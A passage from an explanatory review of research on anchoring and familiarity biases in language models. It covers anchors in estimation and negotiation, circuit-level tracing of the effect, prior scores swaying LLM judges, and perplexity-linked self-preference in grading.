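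Memorisation can hide anchoring as well as imitate it, because a model that has memorised the answer can give it without using the anchor. When a question asks for the price of an invented commodity, the number in the question is the only information available, and Bose points out that relying on it may be rational. The most useful questions are about real quantities that a model can estimate but has not memorised.

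A test also needs a prompt without an anchor. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) kept the sentence about a slot machine and replaced only its number with a string of Xs of the same token length. Any difference between the answers to the two prompts must then come from the number. Deleting the whole sentence would be less ideal, because any extra sentence may affect the answer.

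*Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that models gave the same images with and without an anchor. The size of the shift varied 4.3-fold between models and also depended on how the anchor was worded. One wording led Qwen3-VL-4B to copy an anchor of 8, while wordings that presented the number as other people's opinion generally had the weakest effect.

Multiple-choice tests must also account for order and labelling, because models can favour an answer for its letter or its place in the list. *Anchored Answers* (2025), where "anchor" means a position rather than a number, traces such a preference inside GPT-2. Owusu and colleagues dealt with this by averaging each model's probabilities over 20 random orders of the options. They also found that the effect of anchors depended on the number of options. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had nine options, low anchors lowered its expected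 value and high anchors raised it on 66 of 100 questions. With two options, this happened on only 2 questions, so a researcher who had used the shorter list might have concluded that anchors did not affect the model.

### Confidence, knowledge and newer models

People who think they know a subject well are less prone to anchoring. In *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) found a similar pattern in models. Confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, and models with low confidence were susceptible even when they were accurate. Confidence here means how strongly a model's probabilities favour one answer over the rest.

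Anchors may affect uncertain models more than confident ones partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose an anchor triples the odds of the option that matches it. If a model confident in another answer had given that option a probability of 0.01, the probability rises to about 0.03. If an uncertain model had given it 0.2, the probability rises to about 0.43. This difference does not depend on which model had the right answer.

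Knowledge has also become an obstacle to testing current models. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested models including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 50 factual questions. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. A prompt presented each number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable source. The anchoring index used logarithms, so that it measured ratios rather than differences:

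anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

If the true value is 600, the anchors are 900 and 400. Estimates of 660 and 560 would give ln(1.18) ÷ ln(2.25), or about 0.20.

With random anchors, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, and gpt-oss-120b's was 0.04. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had an index of about 0.95, which is almost complete copying. This gap does not show that the larger models would resist an anchor when they are unsure. In a trial run, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini knew so many of the answers that Jhang, following rules set in advance, dropped anchoring from the main statistical tests for those models. Thirty of the 50 questions came from a set that Huang and colleagues had chosen to be unfamiliar to language models, but questions that were hard enough for the models of 2025 can be too easy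 a year later.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a judgment with no stored answer to recall, the sentence in a shoplifting case. It gave a model called Jev the same description of the case each time, after a line stating the total from a toss of two dice. The average sentence implied by Jev's answers changed with that total. Jev had no general difficulty with misleading questions. It answered correctly in all 500 attempts at each of nine short puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer.

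The dice sentence contained no instruction for Jev to compare anything with the total, and people are barely affected by numbers that just happen to be nearby. But a person can overlook a number on a restaurant sign, whereas a model processes every token of its prompt, and users usually have a reason for what they put in a prompt.

The effect also appears when models count. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) links distorted error counts to numbers in the prompt. Small anchoring indices on factual questions are therefore weak evidence that a model will resist anchors when it cannot recall the answer.

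### Price negotiations

In a negotiation, the opening offer can act as an anchor. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from online classified advertisements. The models negotiated over each item twice, with different buyer and seller personalities, for a total of 322 negotiations per condition. In the anchoring condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price but did not say how far above. In another condition, they also told the buyer about this tactic.

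They scored the outcome by the buyer's utility:

buyer's utility = (highest acceptable price − agreed price) ÷ (highest acceptable price − target price)

The buyer's utility is 1 at the target price and 0 at the highest acceptable price. The researchers set that limit at 70 per cent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's, without telling the models. In one negotiation over an apartment, the targets were $1,530 and $2,550, so the limit was $2,244. Without the tactic, the two sides agreed on $2,150, which gave the buyer a utility of 94 ÷ 714, or 0.13. When the seller opened higher, they agreed on $2,450, and the buyer's utility was −0.29.

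| Model on both sides | Buyer's utility without the tactic | Seller opens high | Seller opens high and buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

Every model paid more when the seller opened with a high price. GPT-4o's loss of 0.37 was about a quarter of the gap between the two target prices. Warning the buyer reduced the loss but did not eliminate it, and warnings have a similar effect on anchoring in people. The buyers' randomly assigned "Big Five" personality traits did not correlate significantly with the size of the loss.

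In 32 of 50 negotiations that Takenami and colleagues examined closely, GPT-4o gave higher satisfaction ratings as a buyer when the seller had opened high, even though the final price was higher. The researchers suggest that a large concession from a high opening price looks like a success.

It is less clear that the higher prices are an anchoring effect. A seller instructed to open high may also bargain harder afterwards, and the final price depends on both sides. The opening offer is also evidence of what the seller might accept, so a buyer would be unwise to ignore it completely. A scripted seller that changed only its opening price would separate the effect of the anchor from the effect of the seller's other behaviour.

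### Reasoning and other remedies

Takenami and colleagues also replaced the buyer with reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they reply. QwQ, built from Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 in utility when the seller opened high, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5. When warned about the tactic, QwQ lost nothing on average. Without a warning, OpenAI's o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o (0.40 against 0.38), but with one it lost less (0.20 against 0.32). Reasoning seems to have helped o1 use the warning, but not resist the anchor without it.

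In Huang and colleagues' test, the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, had the lowest shares of anchored questions. But they differ from the other models in size and training as well. QwQ and Qwen2.5 make a better comparison because QwQ derives from Qwen2.5, but the additional training may have changed more than the length of the reasoning.

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they asked the models to think carefully, the share of anchored questions rose from 34.7 to 36.8 per cent in Llama and from 40 to 43 per cent in Qwen. Letting the models revise their answers also increased the share, as did giving Llama background knowledge, which brought its share to 50.5 per cent. Further training on unanchored conversations lowered the shares by at most three percentage points.

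The most successful remedy was to ask the model to set out a standard for a good answer before giving one. This reduced Llama's share to 24.7 per cent but left Qwen's almost unchanged at 40.8 per cent. Qwen showed less anchoring in the two-message format but more for unrelated numbers, where it rose from 35 to 50 per cent of questions. Some of this increase may be random variation in the answers, which the measure for unrelated numbers does not separate from anchoring. None of the remedies worked reliably across both models and both formats.

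Asking for several estimates has also given mixed results. Jhang had models give five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. This cut the index for random anchors from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. The five estimates appear in a single reply, so each can influence the next. Averaging them will not remove an error they share.

### Tracing the effect inside a model

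Owusu and colleagues converted 100 questions from a public database of human anchoring experiments into multiple-choice form to find out how an anchor influences a model's answer. Each question has nine options: the correct value, the low anchor, the high anchor and values in between. In one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. Because the model replies with a single letter, its response depends only on the logits of nine tokens.

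Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both showed anchoring, in their base and instruction-tuned versions. High anchors raised the expected value least in the tuned Llama, by 2 per cent of the range of options, and most in the tuned Qwen, by 20 per cent. In the question with options from 15 to 49 days, 20 per cent of the range would be about 7 days.

To trace the effect, the researchers needed a single number that captures it. They used the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matches the anchor:

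m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

Suppose m falls from 2.0 after the control prompt with Xs to 0.7 after the anchored prompt, a change of −1.3. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, the correct option goes from about 7.4 times as probable as the anchor option to about twice as probable. The average change in m was negative for every model and both anchors. After high anchors, it ranged from −0.31 in the base Llama to −7.10 in the tuned Qwen.

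This measure only roughly tracks the change in expected value. For high anchors, the rank correlation between the two was 0.73 and 0.75 in the base models but only 0.18 in the tuned Llama. Conclusions about the pathways in the tuned Llama are therefore weaker evidence of how far its overall estimate moves.

All four models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each token. These components produce numbers called activations. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt but replace some activations with those from another prompt. If this changes the answer, the replaced activations carry information that distinguishes the prompts.

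Owusu and colleagues used patching to test circuits, small sets of components or of the connections between them. They ran the control prompt, left the circuit alone and overwrote everything else with activations from the anchored prompt. If the circuit carries the anchor's influence, m should stay close to its value for the control prompt. They called this property faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m with circuit − m anchored) ÷ (m control − m anchored)

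In the example above, a circuit that kept m at 1.74 would have a faithfulness of (1.74 − 0.7) ÷ (2.0 − 0.7), or 0.8.

A model of this size has too many connections to test every possible circuit, so the researchers estimated the importance of each connection. They multiplied the difference in activation between the two prompts by the sensitivity of m to that activation, then built circuits from the highest-ranked connections. The best version of the method averaged the sensitivity over several steps between the prompts.

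Averaged over circuits of different sizes, this version had a faithfulness of 0.92 to 0.97 when it selected connections (edges) and 0.60 to 0.71 when it selected whole components. Random sets of connections scored about 0.25 to 0.33. The anchor's influence therefore seems to pass through particular connections rather than come from a few biased components. Some of the advantage of selecting connections is expected, though, because one component can have many connections, which allows a finer selection.

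### Do the same pathways carry every anchor?

Low and high anchors push a model's answer in opposite directions, but their effects run through mostly the same pathways. When Owusu and colleagues kept the top 5 per cent of connections for each anchor, the two circuits shared about two-thirds of their connections. Averaged over all sizes, a circuit found with one anchor was nearly as faithful for the other anchor (0.93 to 0.98) as the circuit found with that other anchor.

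Base and tuned versions of a model shared almost as many connections, 64 to 66 per cent. But small circuits were less reliable when moved from one version to the other. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits containing 5 per cent of connections. A value of 1 means the circuit recovers the whole effect, and a higher value means it overshoots.

| Anchor and model | Circuit found with the same anchor and model | Circuit found with the opposite anchor | Circuit found in the other version of the model |
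|---|---|---|---|
| Low, Qwen base | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Low, Qwen tuned | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Low, Llama base | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Low, Llama tuned | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| High, Qwen base | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| High, Qwen tuned | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| High, Llama base | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| High, Llama tuned | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Circuits for low anchors transferred poorly between the base and tuned versions of Qwen. The tuned version's circuit recovered only 29 per cent of the effect in the base version, and the base version's circuit overshot the effect by 86 per cent in the tuned one. Circuits for high anchors mostly transferred well between versions. At this size, some circuits also failed to transfer between low and high anchors, particularly in the tuned Qwen. But even circuits from the other version scored at least 0.90 when averaged over all circuit sizes. Instruction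 tuning seems to preserve the general pathway but change which connections matter most, so a repair designed for a base model would need to be tested again after tuning.

The important connections in the pathways start mostly in the earlier layers in Llama, but mostly in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Huang and colleagues had earlier concluded that anchoring is shallow. They patched activations at particular words in ten questions that had shown anchoring, and found that the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers. But they ran this test only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both groups found an early effect in Llama using different questions and methods, which makes that finding more credible. The Qwen results suggest that it does not apply to language models in general.

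Knowing the number's route through the model does not show how the model uses it. The anchor appears twice in these prompts, in the slot-machine sentence and among the options. The model may simply favour any option already mentioned in the text, or it may treat the number as evidence about the answer. Both would produce the same shift, and the control prompt cannot separate them because its version of the slot-machine sentence contains no number.

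For the same reason, the circuit may not be specific to irrelevant numbers. It could be how the model normally uses any number in its prompt, including relevant ones. Testing the circuit on prompts where the number is relevant would help settle this. If the same connections carry both kinds of number, blocking them would reduce anchoring but also make the model worse at using relevant numbers.

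## Earlier scores as anchors for language-model judges

When a language model grades a text, it answers with a number, so an earlier score in its context could act as an anchor. That score may come from a previous round of grading, from another judge, or from the model itself a few words earlier in the same reply. Stureborg and colleagues studied the last case in a 2024 paper, which was an early attempt to apply the names of both human biases, anchoring and familiarity, to language-model judges.

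The main data set, SummEval, contains 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles. Human experts had rated every summary for coherence (how well the sentences work together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (the quality of each sentence) and relevance (the choice of content). The judges were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which usually gave scores from 1 to 10. The perplexity analysis behind the claim of familiarity bias used the same summaries.

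### Halo or anchoring?

GPT-4 scored all four qualities in one reply, with coherence first and consistency second. Its scores for these two correlated at r = 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' ratings. Squaring these correlations shows that the two scores shared about 96 per cent of their variation for GPT-4 and 10 per cent for the experts. Stureborg and colleagues called this an anchoring effect, because the coherence score was already part of the input when GPT-4 produced the consistency score. They accepted that some of this influence is valid, but thought it was large enough to make the scores worse.

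The correlation alone cannot show that the first score influenced the second. People who form a good overall impression of something tend to rate each of its qualities highly, even without an anchor, which psychologists call the halo effect. A teacher who likes an essay may be generous about both its style and its argument, whichever is marked first. GPT-4's four scores may likewise have reflected one general assessment of the summary. The comparison with the experts also exaggerates the difference, because the experts gave most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and ratings that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly with anything.

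A second experiment is more relevant to anchoring because it changed the order of the scores. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate coherence first, second, third or fourth, and measured its agreement with the experts using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of summaries that two raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.400 when coherence was rated first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. Ignoring ties, the fall from 0.400 to 0.368 means that GPT-3.5 and the experts put 68.4 per cent of pairs in the same order instead of 70 per cent.

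That is a small loss, and it does not show that the coherence scores moved towards the earlier ones. They may have become less accurate as the reply grew longer. A direct test would replace the first score with a random number and check whether the next score moved towards it.

Another comparison suggests that scoring the qualities together changed GPT-4's ratings only modestly. Scores given together and scores given one at a time had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.513, where 1 is perfect agreement. But repeated scores from the same prompt reached only 0.587, so most of the disagreement seems to come from GPT-4's scores varying even when the prompt is the same.

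Halo is hard to measure because good writing is often good in several ways at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used a statistical model to remove the correlation that the essays' real quality would produce, and counted only the remainder as halo. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one set of English school essays and 0.37 on a second. The two trained human raters had values of 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the same human raters had values of only 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model contained no judges.

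Sunkavalli also had six cheaper models rate Portuguese-language exam essays on five skills, either in a single call or in a separate call for each skill. Separate calls reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. A judge in a separate call has no access to its other scores, so anchoring on them cannot explain the remaining 0.16. Anchoring may explain the reduction, but reading all five criteria together could also encourage a single overall impression.

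Stureborg and colleagues recommend asking for one quality at a time, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows this advice in its main experiments. The advice is sound whether the cause is the halo effect or anchoring.

### A low score from an earlier round

If an experimenter chooses the earlier score at random, halo can't explain any effect it has on the later score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They studied a common setup in which a judge scores a text, sends it back for revision if the score is too low, and then scores the new version. The earlier score may still be in the prompt when the judge scores the revision.

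Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.0. GPT-5.2 had written the texts, which were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, to be competent but not exceptional. There were three versions of the prompt:

- The baseline prompt contained the task, the text and the grading criteria.
- The revision prompt added that the text was a revision.
- The prior-score prompt also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99.

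The texts were the same under all three prompts, so independent judgments should have had the same average. Each model scored each text 100 times per prompt at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses tokens. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 produced usable scores. The table compares the prior-score prompt with the baseline. Its intervals reflect variation among the 20 texts, not among repeated calls on the same text.

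| Model | Change in average score | 95 per cent interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
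| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, though two of them only just. The two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. A lower score is most likely to change acceptance when a text is close to the pass mark, which is why Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B had similar drops in score but different drops in acceptance. The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest Cohen's d (0.71, against 0.44 for Claude) because its scores varied less to begin with. The average drop was about 0.3 points for creative writing, factual answers and summaries, but only 0.05 for code reviews.

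Texts that start near the top of the scale have little room to rise, so their scores could drop without any anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked at the 60 combinations of model and text with a baseline average of at least 3.0 and below 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points, so the ceiling alone does not explain the result.

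Some of the drop may come from telling the judge that the text is a revision. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had already listed a "refinement-aware" bias, in which a judge scores an answer differently when told that it has been refined. In a closer test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave a piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with the baseline prompt, 4.80 with the revision prompt and 4.36 with the prior-score prompt. The drop from 4.80 to 4.36 is not due to the prior score alone, because the prior-score prompt also gave the attempt number, and a text on its fourth attempt sounds weak whatever its last score was.

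### Does the value of the earlier score matter?

Every prior score in this experiment was below the pass mark, so anchoring would lower the judges' scores. But scores would also fall if any sign of an earlier failure made the judges stricter. Kapetanovic and colleagues left out passing scores because a text that passes does not return for another round. That suits the workflow they had in mind, but it means they tested only for a downward shift.

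Different low scores can still help separate the two explanations. If judgments move towards the anchor, a prior score of 1.0 should lower them more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried four prior scores in that range on the piece of creative writing and recorded the probability of each first digit in GPT-4.1's score. With the baseline prompt, the probability was 0.926 for a 5 and 0.074 for a 4. With any of the four prior scores, the probability of a 4 was almost exactly 1.

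They describe this as a threshold-like response, in which the presence of a prior score matters but its value hardly does. This fits poorly with the idea that the judge's score is pulled towards the prior one. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern faintly, while two larger Llama models barely responded.

However, the first digit is a crude measure. GPT-4.1's average of 4.36 shows that it was using decimals, and a move from 4.2 to 4.5 would not change the first digit. The value of the prior score clearly mattered in another test, in which GPT-4.1's score for a summary rose by 0.267 points for each additional point in the prior score.

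This slope is an anchoring index, not far below the 0.36 for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. If the relation was linear, a prior score of 1.0 lowered GPT-4.1's average from 4.25 to about 3.42, while a prior score of 3.9 lowered it only to about 4.20. A pull towards the anchor would produce this difference. One model and two texts are too few to show which pattern is more common.

### Studies with high anchors

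Experiments with both high and low anchors give better evidence that ratings move towards the anchor. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, models rated the visual appeal of 700 street photographs, each with a line such as "Rate this image as 8/10" written on it, with anchors from 0 to 10. For MiniCPM-V-4, an anchor of 0 lowered the average rating by 1.93 points and an anchor of 8 raised it by 1.04. Across six models, the correlation between the anchor and the rating ranged from 0.35 to 0.79. However, the line reads like an instruction, so some of the effect may come from models following it.

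Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, had models grade 98 health research papers from 1 to 4. Each prompt included a score supposedly given by another model, and every paper appeared with all four possible scores. In the main setting, which used Llama-3.1-8B, the supplied and final scores had a correlation of 0.32 and were identical in 32 per cent of cases. A judge that ignored the supplied score would match it 25 per cent of the time, so outright copying was uncommon.

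When Preiss and Yang supplied the score that human reviewers had given, accuracy rose in all seven combinations of model and prompt they compared. For Llama-3.1-405B, it rose from 64 to 84 per cent. In the main setting, 31 of the 68 scores that had been too low became correct, as did 38 of the 82 that had been too high. But 51 scores that had been correct became wrong, even though the prompt now contained the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B's grades evidently vary a good deal anyway, so the supplied score probably did not cause all the corrections.

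Other studies add earlier scores to the prompt together with other material, which makes the scores' effect hard to isolate. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that including a reference answer marked as worth 5 points changed 35 to 49 per cent of scores on two data sets. Their comparison prompt had no reference answer, so the answer itself may have caused the changes. Even a trivial change, writing the scale in Roman numerals, changed 16 to 34 per cent of scores on the same data sets.

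Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had the model Grok grade 50 student reports separately and in one long conversation that kept the earlier reports and grades. Grading in one conversation shifted the grades significantly. Reversing the order of the reports did not significantly change the overall distribution of grades, but it changed how individual students ranked. Agreement between the rankings from the two orders was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with at least 0.67 for repeated separate gradings.

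The order of reviews might matter when a model combines them into one decision. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) estimated that the first reviewer's score had a weight of 0.255 in GPT-4o's decisions and 0.193 in human committees' decisions. The difference is modest, and the sample was only 50 papers.

### When an earlier score is evidence

A judge that responds to an earlier score makes an error only if it should have ignored that score. Preiss and Yang told their judges to treat the supplied score as a "Bayesian prior" and to depart from it only if the paper gave substantial evidence for doing so, so a judge that moved towards the score was following instructions.

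Even without such an instruction, an honest score from another judge is informative. If the two judges' errors are independent, the best estimate of a text's quality is a weighted average of their scores, with this weight on the earlier one:

weight = (own error)² ÷ ((own error)² + (earlier judge's error)²)

Suppose a judge's own reading suggests a score of 4.2, with a typical error of 0.5, and an earlier judge with a typical error of 1.0 gave the text 3.0. The earlier score should get a weight of 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2, so the best estimate is 4.2 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 3.96. The judge should therefore fail a text that it would have passed on its own reading. This drop of 0.24 is about as large as the drops for several models in the table above. The weight should be smaller if the text has improved since the earlier score or if both judges tend to make the same mistakes, and zero if the earlier score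 is random.

Kapetanovic and colleagues presented random scores as genuine, so they claim only that the models' judgments were not independent of those scores, not that models knowingly follow random values. People in anchoring experiments may likewise take a number as a hint. Independence is still a useful norm for many systems. If a company uses a second score to check the first, it learns less when the second partly repeats the first.

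They examined the same question in industry data, with labels instead of numbers. The 441 messages came from a system that checks marketing campaigns, and people had labelled each one compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. When GPT-4.1 reclassified the 222 errors without seeing the old labels, it corrected 48. Including the wrong label in the prompt reduced the model's corrections to 25, a drop of 48 per cent.

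For the other 219 messages, Kapetanovic and colleagues supplied a wrong label chosen at random. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the supplied wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.18 per cent). Its agreement with the supplied label rose from 11.4 to 18.7 per cent of the messages, so the content of the label mattered here.

A label deserves some weight if its source is as accurate as the judge. Without the labels, GPT-4.1 was right about 48 + 167 = 215 of the 441 messages, or 49 per cent, which is no better than the older classifier. Since the experiment supplied only wrong labels, it measured the harm from using them but not the benefit of using correct ones.

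### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on GPT-4.1. One instruction told it to analyse each grading criterion separately before giving a score, a form of chain-of-thought prompting. The other warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and any mention of revision. The results for the summary were as follows:

| Instruction | Average at baseline | Average with a prior score | Change |
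|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Step-by-step analysis made the drop larger and nearly doubled the influence of the prior score's value, from 0.267 to 0.506 points for each point of the prior score. The warning reduced that influence to almost nothing (−0.007) but left the overall drop about the same. GPT-4.1 may have stopped using the number while still treating the text as one that had failed before. The warning also raised scores in general, enough to move the average with a prior score from below the pass mark to above it.

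The warning worked better on the industry data. With it, GPT-4.1's accuracy on messages that the older classifier had labelled correctly was 74.4 per cent with or without a wrong label in the prompt, and only 7 of 163 correct judgments switched to that label. With step-by-step analysis, 20 of 149 switched. When GPT-4.1 saw the classifier's own wrong labels, either instruction doubled the number it corrected, from 25 to 50. Warnings also have mixed success with people.

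Removing the earlier score from the prompt is more reliable than a warning, but removing all context would make some judges worse. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) found that judges gave high ratings to 97.5 per cent of correct answers with the answer key and to only 73.3 per cent without it. Other agents' opinions were less helpful, raising some judges' ratings of identical answers and lowering others'. Guerra and colleagues recommend comparing ratings made with and without such opinions.

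Some developers deliberately add scores to the prompt. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes giving a judge a good example, a bad one or both, with their scores, so that it uses the scale more consistently. Those scores define the scale using other texts, whereas an earlier score for the same text is an opinion about what the judge has to assess. A system can still use the earlier score without showing it to the judge, by combining it with the judge's own score in a fixed formula. The operator can weight the earlier score by how accurate such scores have been in the past.

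## Do language-model judges prefer familiar text?

Zajonc repeatedly showed people words and faces and measured whether they came to like them more. Stureborg and colleagues treated a summary's low perplexity as a sign of familiarity, without repeating any text.

Training a model on a text raises the probability it assigns to that text and similar ones. Low perplexity can therefore be a sign that the model was trained on similar text, but sentences that repeat their own words and new sentences in plain grammar are also easy to predict.

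### Predictable summaries get higher scores

Stureborg and colleagues grouped the summaries by score, from 1 to 5, and averaged the perplexities in each group. The table compares the summaries that scored 2 with those that scored 5.

| Quality | GPT-4, score 2 | GPT-4, score 5 | Experts, score 2 | Experts, score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
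| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

The experts also gave higher scores to more predictable summaries. A summary with garbled sentences has a high perplexity and deserves a low score, so even a perfect judge would tend to favour low perplexity. Only a stronger preference than the human raters' can count as bias. For coherence, GPT-4's preference was much stronger. Perplexity fell by 2.81 from the summaries it scored low to those it scored high, but by only 0.44 for the experts. For fluency, the falls were almost the same, at 1.44 for GPT-4 and 1.32 for the experts.

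GPT-4 also tended to give higher scores to summaries of articles with lower perplexity. Articles had an average perplexity of 8.32 when GPT-4 gave their summaries a 2 for coherence, and 6.51 when it gave them a 5. With the experts' scores, the averages were 7.67 and 7.63. A summary of an unusual article can be coherent, so GPT-4 seems to have responded to something irrelevant. But summaries often reuse the article's wording, so this pattern may partly reflect the same preference for predictable summaries.

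The perplexities came from an older model, so a summary that was predictable to that model may have been less predictable to GPT-4. The averages also depend on how often each rater used each score. If GPT-4 gave few 5s and the experts gave many, only the summaries GPT-4 ranked highest would get a 5 from it. Those summaries could then have a lower average perplexity than the ones the experts scored 5, even if GPT-4 and the experts ranked all the summaries in the same order.

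Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the excess more directly. They called it likelihood bias, which describes the measurement without assuming anything about exposure. For each text, they subtracted the human score from the model's score, after putting both on the same scale, and compared the result with the text's log-probability:

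bias score = rank correlation between log-probability and (model's score − human score)

Suppose four texts have log-probabilities of −20, −30, −40 and −50, and the model's score minus the human score is 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.5 respectively. Ranking the texts by log-probability and by this difference gives the same order except that the middle two are swapped, so the bias score is 0.8. A score of 0 would mean that the model's errors did not tend to favour predictable text.

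GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B graded outputs from two tasks, writing sentences from structured data and correcting grammatical errors. The bias in overall scores was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama on the first task, and 0.43 and 0.21 on the second. On the first task, both models were most biased when grading relevance, which depends on the input as well as the wording, and less biased when grading fluency.

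These figures can also overstate the bias. If a model's scores reflect a real difference in quality that the human raters missed, and the better text is also more predictable, the model's correct judgment counts as bias. The log-probability is summed over the whole text rather than averaged per token, so shorter texts tend to have higher values, and a preference for brevity could look like likelihood bias.

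OpenAI did not provide the probabilities for GPT-3.5, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama's for both judges. GPT-3.5's scores followed these probabilities more closely than Llama's own scores did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if each judge favoured text that was familiar to it in particular. A difference in skill probably doesn't explain this on the grammar task, where the two models agreed with people about equally well. GPT-3.5 may have been responding to some feature of plain, conventional text that makes such text predictable to most models.

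### From predictability to self-preference

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, suggests that a preference for predictable text could explain self-preference, the tendency of a judge to rate its own answers above equally good answers from others. A model's own output is usually predictable to it, because the model generates text by choosing probable tokens.

One study used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two chatbots. Eight of those chatbots then judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases (94 per cent) where they preferred its answer to a rival's, but in 118 of the 278 cases (42 per cent) where they preferred the rival's. The difference between these rates, 0.52, was GPT-4's self-preference score, the highest of the eight.

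Much of that difference could arise without any bias. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 per cent of pairs, and people pick the better answer 90 per cent of the time. People will then prefer the rival's answer in 18 per cent of pairs, and they will be wrong in half of those. A perfect judge would agree with them 50 per cent of the time in these pairs and 99 per cent of the time in the others, giving it a self-preference score of 0.49.

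To look for the cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often people and models chose the first answer in each group. Of the six models other than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, four favoured low perplexity more strongly than people did. For most of the models, the preference was about as strong whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. Every model also had a lower average perplexity for its own answers. The researchers concluded that judges prefer their own answers because those answers are more familiar.

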